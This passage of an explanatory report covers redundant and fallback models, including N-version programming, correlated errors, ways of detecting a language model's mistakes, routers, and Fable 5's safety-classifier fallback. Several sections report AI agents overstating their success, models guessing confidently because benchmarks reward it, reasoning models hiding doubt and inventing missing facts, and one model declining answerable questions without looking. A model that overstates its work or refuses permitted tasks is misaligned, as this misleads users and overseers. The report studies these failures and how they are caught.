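In the overlapping case, this happens once the alternative is wrong on more than about 87 percent of the caught errors. The danger grows as the primary model improves, because a larger share of the alarms is then false. If the primary model were wrong on only 1 percent of inputs and q0 were 10 percent, the alternative could correct at most 7 errors per 1,000 inputs but would replace about 10 correct outputs with wrong ones.

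### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several components fail together. Identical copies of a program are an extreme case, because they all contain the same faults. N-version programming, which Chen and Avižienis proposed in 1978, is meant to avoid this. Separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority output. If three versions failed independently, each on one input in 1,000, a majority would fail on about three inputs in a million.

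*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

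Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed.

Overall reliability would have been a misleading guide to choosing an alternative from this group. Version 25 failed on 97 of the million tests, and version 8 failed on 323, including 94 of those 97. Version 6 failed on 1,149 tests, but on none of those 97. With a monitor that rarely raised false alarms, version 6 would be a far better alternative to version 25 than version 8 would, despite failing more often overall. But if the monitor also rejected 10 percent of version 25's correct outputs, version 6 would introduce about 115 failures, more than the 97 it could correct.

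About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result when the computer rounds numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked only one of these angles. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so keeping the two groups apart had not prevented these faults.

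Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that a system of several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but that it may still be worth having.

### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model of how programs can fail together even when their programmers never communicate. The key is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

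E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term, the squared mean failure probability, is the probability of joint failure if the models fail independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the more difficulty varies, the further the probability of joint failure rises above the first term.

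Suppose one runway image in ten is hazy, and two detectors each fail on 55 percent of hazy images and 5 percent of clear ones. Each detector is wrong on 10 percent of images overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 percent. The actual figure is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25 percent.

Now suppose the monitor rejects every hazy image. Out of 100 such images, the primary detector gets about 55 wrong. The alternative also gets about 55 wrong, though not exactly the same ones, so switching doesn't reduce the number of errors. A monitor that recognises difficult inputs can help decide when to ask a person even if it is useless for switching between two models with the same weaknesses. The networks in a deep ensemble have nearly the same weaknesses, since they share a design and a training set.

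An alternative with different weaknesses can do better. If the two models have failure probabilities θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), the covariance replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If inputs that are hard for one model tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the models fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For the most critical systems, tests cannot establish how rare joint failures are. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 inputs, and their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 100 million. Showing that the joint failure rate is no higher would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli therefore argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers can neither confirm independence by experiment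 at such low failure rates nor assume it.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

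In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. The most common shared mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can outvote it. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. Shared mistakes were harder to outvote, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

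### Shared wrong answers in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

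Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

These figures matter most for a monitor that raises an alarm when two models disagree. If the models give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the inputs that both get wrong, the monitor misses those errors. The figures do not estimate q1, because switching to a wrong answer gains nothing, even if that answer differs from the primary model's.

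In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Even a switch that always picked a correct model when there was one would have gotten about 1.3 percent of the questions wrong.

### Ways to make models differ

Engineers can vary the model, its instructions or its inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of variation in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They then discarded the programs that failed basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest.

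Voting raised the share of problems solved from 88 percent for a single program to 91 percent for groups of five. This was 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The table gives the same percentage for groups of three programs that did or did not share a feature.

| Feature | Same in all three programs | Different in at least two |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt style | 41% | 44% |
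| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Language model | 27% | 44% |

Changing the prompt hardly mattered. Using different models helped most, and the choice of models also made a large difference. Groups of three drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59 percent of the possible improvement.

Programs can also fail on different tests because of the same mistake. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on its layout. Tests on one set of inputs may therefore make two programs look more independent than they are.

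Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more wrong answers. The studies used different tasks, and the first counted failures on the same test while the second counted identical wrong answers. Their results don't support a general rule about whether a stronger alternative will fail more independently.

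Vision systems can also vary the camera. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared this with varying the detector, using a driving simulator and 2,000 images from each camera. One test ran up to five detectors of different designs on the same image. The other ran one detector on images from up to five cameras, mounted as much as 0.6 m to either side of the centre. They calculated the share of detections that at least one version got right, counting both real objects and false boxes.

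With one detector and one camera, this share was 81 percent. It rose to 96 percent with five detectors and to 90 percent with five cameras. The detectors' designs also mattered. FCOS and SSD, which differ in design, reached 93 percent as a pair, compared with 84 percent for two members of the YOLO family. The test may understate the value of extra cameras, because Nagao and Machida scored every box against the view from the central camera, and objects appear in slightly different places from the side.

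### Voting and switching

A majority vote needs most of the models to agree on the right answer, while a switch needs only one model to be right, as long as it chooses that model. Results for votes therefore don't directly show how well a switch would perform.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models. The best single model answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 percent right. The vote did poorly because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which is the score a perfect switch would reach. A real switch would have to beat the best single model's 90.5 percent to be worth using.

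Other votes also added little to the best single model. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the best pair of models reached 97 percent, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98 percent. Nagao and Machida scored the combined detections by mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality from 0 to 1. As they added detectors, the score peaked at 0.609 with four, compared with 0.588 for the best single detector. Adding a fifth, the weakest of the group, lowered the score to 0.559 under the same voting rule. With several cameras, every vote scored below the central camera alone.

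A vote can also overrule the only model that is right. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes using 3f + 1 AI modules to tolerate f faulty ones, and relies on differences in design to prevent shared mistakes. In one of its examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth identifies it as a person, so the car drives on. If fog had misled the four modules in the same way, the vote would have overruled the one that correctly identified a person.

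Another option is to treat disagreement as a sign of error. Knight and Leveson describe a system on the Airbus A310 in which two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to keep flying and land safely. This design works without determining which program is right, but it misses errors that both programs make in the same way.

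A system can also use disagreement between models to decide when to withhold an answer. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (Matsuda, Machida and Lo, 2026) uses several models to suggest which library functions a programmer should call. The best single model was right on 46.3 percent of requests. A group of three models, with a vote and extra filters, rejected 80.7 percent of requests and was right on 83.8 percent of the rest. The group therefore answered only about 16 of every 100 requests correctly, compared with 46 for the single model. A fair comparison would let the single model reject as many requests as the group did.

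The recovery block is the classical software design closest to model switching. It runs a primary program, checks the output with an acceptance test, and runs an alternative program if the output fails. Nogueira and colleagues plan to study recovery blocks, but their published results cover voting.

To estimate q1 for a particular switch, engineers have to run the alternative on labelled errors that their own monitor has caught. With few such errors, the estimate will be rough. In the overlapping example, the alternative was wrong on 42 of 70 caught errors, so the true q1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 71 percent, which would put the system's error rate between about 7 and 9 percent.

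## Can a language model tell when its answer is wrong?

A language model answers in free text, so it has no fixed list of classes whose probabilities a monitor could compare with a threshold. Researchers have tried four substitutes: the model's own estimate of whether it is right, the agreement between several of its answers, measurements from inside its network, and the output of a separate model that checks the answer.

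### One answer, many wordings

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. That number measures how likely the model is to use those exact words, so it can be low even when the model would nearly always give the same answer, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

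Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it has a 30 percent chance of writing each of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". The chance of an answer that means Paris is then 90 percent, although no single wording is more than 30 percent likely. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. A 20-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of only 0.12. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens offsets this, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that this correction has little theoretical justification.

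Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, because each option can be labelled with a single-token letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on many such tests when the prompt listed the options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

### The model's own estimate

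To get a similar score for free-text answers, Kadavath and colleagues turned the check into a multiple-choice question. The model first answers as usual. It then receives a second prompt with the question and its answer, and has to classify the answer as (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gives to "(A)" is the confidence score, called P(True).

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50 percent and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 solved examples improved calibration more than ranking. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. For the largest model (52 billion parameters), answers that scored above 50 percent were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

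Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is simpler, but the number is often close to useless. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to state, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely they were to answer each question correctly. On trivia questions, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.64. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.91 on simple sums but stayed below 0.70 on every other subject.

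### Agreement between samples

Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model called DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all of them wrong. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, uses this kind of disagreement as a warning:

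1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the samples.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 ≈ 0.80 nats,

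where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats. Another version of the method weights each answer by its probability, and the two performed about equally well.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the only group has a share of 1 and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time and get the best possible score. Even if the model gives the wrong answer only 90 percent of the time, there is a 35 percent chance that ten samples all agree on it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

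The tests of semantic entropy covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and maths word problems, using six models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy calculated from exact wordings. The tests counted every kind of error, so the result suggests that arbitrary errors were common in those models. It is weaker evidence about newer models, whose remaining errors may be more consistent.

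Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. When one answer gave the year a television service began and others gave the exact date, the method treated them as having different meanings and raised a false alarm.

Sampling ten answers and comparing them takes much more computation than answering once. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation with a Bayesian estimate, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier to estimate the entropy from the network's internal values. A classifier trained to estimate semantic entropy is not trained to flag errors that the model repeats in every sample, since their entropy is zero.

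### Probes that read the network

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal values, or activations, as input. It can learn directly from right and wrong answers, so in principle it can also recognise consistent errors. Some probes predict from the question alone, before the model has written anything.

Kadavath and colleagues built an early predictor of this kind, though they retrained the whole model along with it. They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict the share that were right. Its estimates also changed with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, it gave an 18 percent chance of answering correctly, which rose to 78 percent when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer.

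The probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues leaves the model unchanged. They record the activations at the last token of each question, average them separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, and draw a line from the "wrong" average to the "right" one. A new question's score is its position along that line:

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where h is the new question's activations, w is the difference between the two averages and μ is their midpoint. As few as 160 labelled questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

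### Do the signals transfer between subjects?

To test transfer, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe only on trivia and applied it to other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a text classifier that they also trained on trivia but gave only the question's wording, not the model's activations. The table gives the AUROC averaged over their six models.

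| Subject | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier was slightly better on trivia but worse than chance on sums. The probe generalised well to most factual subjects and to sums, which suggests that the activations contain information about the model's competence that the wording does not. On maths word problems, which take several steps, none of the three was much better than chance.

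Training a predictor on a wider range of tasks helps. When Kadavath and colleagues trained theirs only on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.62 on the same kind of word problem. Adding arithmetic, story completion and programming to the training raised the figure to 0.75, even though the predictor had still not been trained on word problems. Semantic entropy avoids this dependence on training data because it needs no labelled errors to produce a score, but engineers still need labelled answers from each subject to choose a threshold.

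### Longer reasoning makes success harder to predict

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning could change the outcome after a probe has made its prediction. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on maths problems and tested them on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with three reasoning settings. They took the majority answer from five attempts as the model's answer.

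| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, small neural network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

More reasoning made the model more accurate but the linear probe less useful. At the highest reasoning setting, the small neural network made up most of the probe's decline, so Lugoloobi and colleagues think the information is still there but in a more complex form. That explanation is uncertain, because on another maths test, where both methods predicted the share of attempts that succeed, the neural network did much worse than the linear probe at the same setting.

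Probes can also run after the model has written its text. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 probe that used the activations of Llama-3-8B to distinguish true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy. Those statements were unambiguous, so the probe would probably be less accurate on a model's own plausible mistakes.

### A separate checking model

A checker reads the finished answer and estimates whether it is right. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained one to rank a model's solutions to maths problems, which substantially improved the results, according to Lugoloobi and colleagues. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge a smaller model's answers more easily than a larger one's, which is some reason to use separate models for answering and checking. A model's own answers may be hard for it to judge because it already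 rates them as plausible.

When a second model checks an answer, its score depends on the checker as well as the answer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when a second model calculates the probability of a text, the result measures the second model's uncertainty. An unusual but correct answer could therefore raise a false alarm. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests systems with an answering model and a verifier, uses the term "over-abstention" for cases where the verifier rejects too many correct answers.

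Checking is harder for long tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents attempted 100 software repairs and a fresh copy of the same model reviewed each one. The reviewer could read the code but not the test results. It estimated at least a 70 percent chance of success for 72 percent of the failed repairs, so a monitor that accepted every repair rated 70 percent or higher would have missed those errors.

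Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced that share to 45 percent. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85 percent chance of success to a one-line fix that added a field to a list. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out and gave the fix 25 percent, and it did fail. But the extra scrutiny raised the cost per repair from $0.23 to $0.52, and with GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the scores of good and bad repairs by almost the same amount. Rescaling the ordinary scores would have corrected that model's overconfidence better, without a second review.

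Every combination of reviewer and repair model was overconfident, including when the reviewer came from another company. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs higher than another model's, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's repairs higher than its own.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

A forecast made before the work starts would be more useful to a switch, because the switch could then send the task elsewhere before the agent spends time on it. Kaddour and colleagues also asked the model for forecasts at that stage, when it could inspect the code but not change it.

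| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repairs that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The forecasts made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewer had more information. A plausible-looking repair may distract the reviewer from how hard the task is. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but all the AUROCs are low.

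Forecasts made during the work did not predict success any better. Claude's average forecast fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent three-quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much for repairs that succeeded as for those that failed. A switch that stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many repairs that went on to succeed.

Newer models are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, had each model read the record of its own finished attempt and forecast its score on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 up to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon, although the models had been prompted to state the main risk. When the hidden cases deliberately differed from those available during the work, the models predicted only 27 percent of the resulting drop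 in score.

The agents overrate some aspects of their work, but in *AgentTime* (2026) they overestimated how long tasks would take them. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 each gave a median forecast of 15 minutes for a set of 222 tasks, but their actual median times were 10, 6 and 13 minutes, respectively.

### Why training and scoring reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They prove that the rate at which a model writes invalid statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model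 will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give that answer zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

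"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. With a target of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80 percent, the expected score is 0.2 and the model should answer. This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t. The scoring removes the reward for guessing, but a model still needs a good estimate of its chances of being right to benefit from it.

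### Questions that have no answer

A model should also abstain when nobody could answer the question as written. For example, nobody can work out how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) separates recognizing such questions from predicting whether a particular model will get an answerable question right.

That example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions left out a necessary detail, while others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88 percent of the time in a sample. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

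Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them less likely to abstain when they should. The two reasoning models they tested abstained 24 percent less often on average than the ordinary models they came from. The drop also occurred in maths and science, where the models often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning frequently expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not reflect this.

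A monitor could read a model's reasoning as well as its answer, but the judge in *AbstentionBench* raised more false alarms when it did so. One of the models had learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work even on questions it could answer. A prompt that described when to abstain worked better, with little loss of precision.

Recent models can abstain reliably in at least some settings. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about changes in land over four decades of satellite images, including 12 that the evidence is insufficient to answer. Each model was given those 12 questions three times. GPT-6 Astra abstained all 36 times and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 35 times.

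The two models differed much more on answerable questions. When these required recognising something in the images, Astra abstained in 39 percent of runs, usually without looking at an image, while Opus abstained in 4 percent. Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, and Opus answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. An abstention by Astra was therefore a poor sign that a question was unanswerable, but another model could have answered many of the questions it declined.

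## How do language-model services switch between models?

A chat service may answer a question with a different model than the one the user chose. Providers often call this a fallback, a term that covers four different triggers, only one of which involves detecting an error.

| Trigger | What the system checks | Does it detect an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Service outage | Whether the model responds at all | No |
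| Hard question | The question, before any model answers | No, it predicts one |
| Doubtful answer | The primary model's answer | Yes |
| Unsafe request | Whether answering could help someone cause harm | No |

Developers can handle outages with ready-made software. LiteLLM, cited in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), offers fallbacks and spreads requests across models. An outage fallback would not trigger if a model were running normally but giving wrong answers.

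### Cascades and routers

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a monitor scores the answer, for example by how closely several sampled answers agree. If the score falls below a threshold, a stronger and more expensive model answers instead, much as the wildlife camera sent uncertain pictures to a server.

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per question, the strong one costs 20, and the cascade sends 30 percent of questions on to the strong model. The cheap model runs on every question, so the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units, or 65 percent less than always using the strong model.

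An expensive monitor can use up much of this saving. If the monitor needs ten answers from the cheap model instead of one, the average cost rises to 10 + 6 = 16. The saving also depends on the difference in price between the models. If the cheap model cost 12 units, the cascade would save money only if it passed fewer than 40 percent of questions to the more expensive model.

A router chooses a model before any model has answered:

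1. It converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. It uses past results on similar questions to estimate how well each model would do.
3. It sends the question to the model with the best expected result, or the best balance of result and cost.

If the router sends 30 percent of questions to the strong model, the average cost is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7, plus the cost of running the router. That is about the same as the cascade, but no user has to wait for two models to answer. However, the router picks a model before there is an answer to check, so it cannot switch to the strong model when the cheap one fails on a question that looked easy.

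*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two early systems. FrugalGPT (2023) tries models in order from small to large, while RouteLLM (2024) trains a router on preference data, a record of which of two answers people liked better. The answer people preferred is not always the correct one.

Cascade routing combines the two approaches. The system picks a model, checks its answer, and either accepts it or picks another model. It can try the models in any order. In a plain cascade of three models that cost 1, 5 and 20, a question that needs the strongest model costs 26, because all three models run. Cascade routing can send that question straight to the strongest model for 20 if it classifies the question as hard.

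### Do routers beat a single good model?

Li and colleagues tested ten routing methods on 33 models and 21 sets of questions. One part of the benchmark used 20 small models of similar size but with different strengths, such as mathematics or programming. The table gives the average accuracy in that part, as listed in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026).

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
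| Random choice of model | 48.8% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
| Best model for each set of questions | 73.1% |
| Perfect choice for each question | 91.6% |

The best router beat the best single model by 3.9 percentage points, about a sixth of the 23.6 points that a perfect choice would have gained. RouterDC did worse than using the best single model for everything.

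Avengers, the best router, relies mainly on grouping similar questions and needs no neural-network training. The top four routers all scored slightly below a rule that uses one model for each set of questions. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that routers mostly learn to tell broad subjects apart, such as mathematics and code, and learn much less about which questions within a subject a given model will get wrong. A separate study of 21 routers, summarised in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, also attributes much of the remaining gap to this weakness.

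Routers do worst on questions that few models answer correctly. On about 12 percent of the test questions, no more than three of the 20 models were right, and the Avengers router picked a correct model for only 25 percent of these questions. A random choice would have succeeded at most 15 percent of the time.

The perfect choice is an unrealistic target because it is made after the results are known, so it includes lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, there would be a 99.7 percent chance that at least one was right, but no router could predict which. A 2026 paper by Chen, cited in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), separates this noise from advantages that a model shows repeatedly. A real router therefore could not achieve the full 23.6-point improvement.

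The other part of the benchmark used 13 large models with different prices. GPT-5 was the most accurate of them. The best routers were up to 4 percent more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. FrugalGPT and another early system, HybridLLM, struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7 percent less accurate than GPT-5, but it chose from its own pool of models, so the gap depends on that pool as well as on the router's choices.

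Speed can matter too. Two of the large models had similar accuracy and cost on one set of tasks, but Li and colleagues estimated that one took 262 seconds to respond and the other took 32. They knew of no router designed to balance accuracy, cost and speed.

### OpenAI's GPT-5 router

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. It consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". After users reached their usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered their questions.

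All four signals concerned the request, so the router judged its difficulty and did not check the answer. OpenAI used measured correctness only to train the router, along with people's preferences and records of when they switched models by hand.

GPT-5's router was out of action for part of its first day, which made the model seem "way dumber", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that OpenAI was also adjusting how the router chose between models, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many users also resented losing control over the choice of model, and that OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users.

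In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second kind of switch in ChatGPT, for sensitive and emotional conversations. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the system could move a single message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Users who didn't ask might not have known about the switch.

OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan on 11 December 2025. Their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* links the change to a conflict between speed and quality, since people expect quick replies but reasoning takes time. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models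 From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired both original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT two months after the change.

### Why Claude Fable 5 hands requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a switch that responds to danger instead of difficulty. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners because its skills in cybersecurity and biology could help attackers. To make the model safe for general use, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. At launch, the process worked as follows:

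1. The classifiers check each request for topics related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. (Distillation means using a model's answers to train a competing model.)
2. If they find nothing, Fable 5 answers.
3. If they flag the request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.
4. The user sees a notice that the model has changed.

The deferral rule would send a question to the model more likely to answer it correctly. This switch sends it to the less capable model, because on these topics a more capable answer may also be more dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scores similarly to Opus 4.8 where the classifiers trigger. In its launch post, Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is much better for the user than a refusal.

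The launch post also states that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure counts every session with a trigger, whether the request was dangerous or harmless, so it does not show the false-alarm rate.

An average can also hide large differences between users. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect many fallbacks in cybersecurity work and does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research. It says that false alarms were least common for the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers as of September 2026, but gives no rates.

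### The hidden restriction

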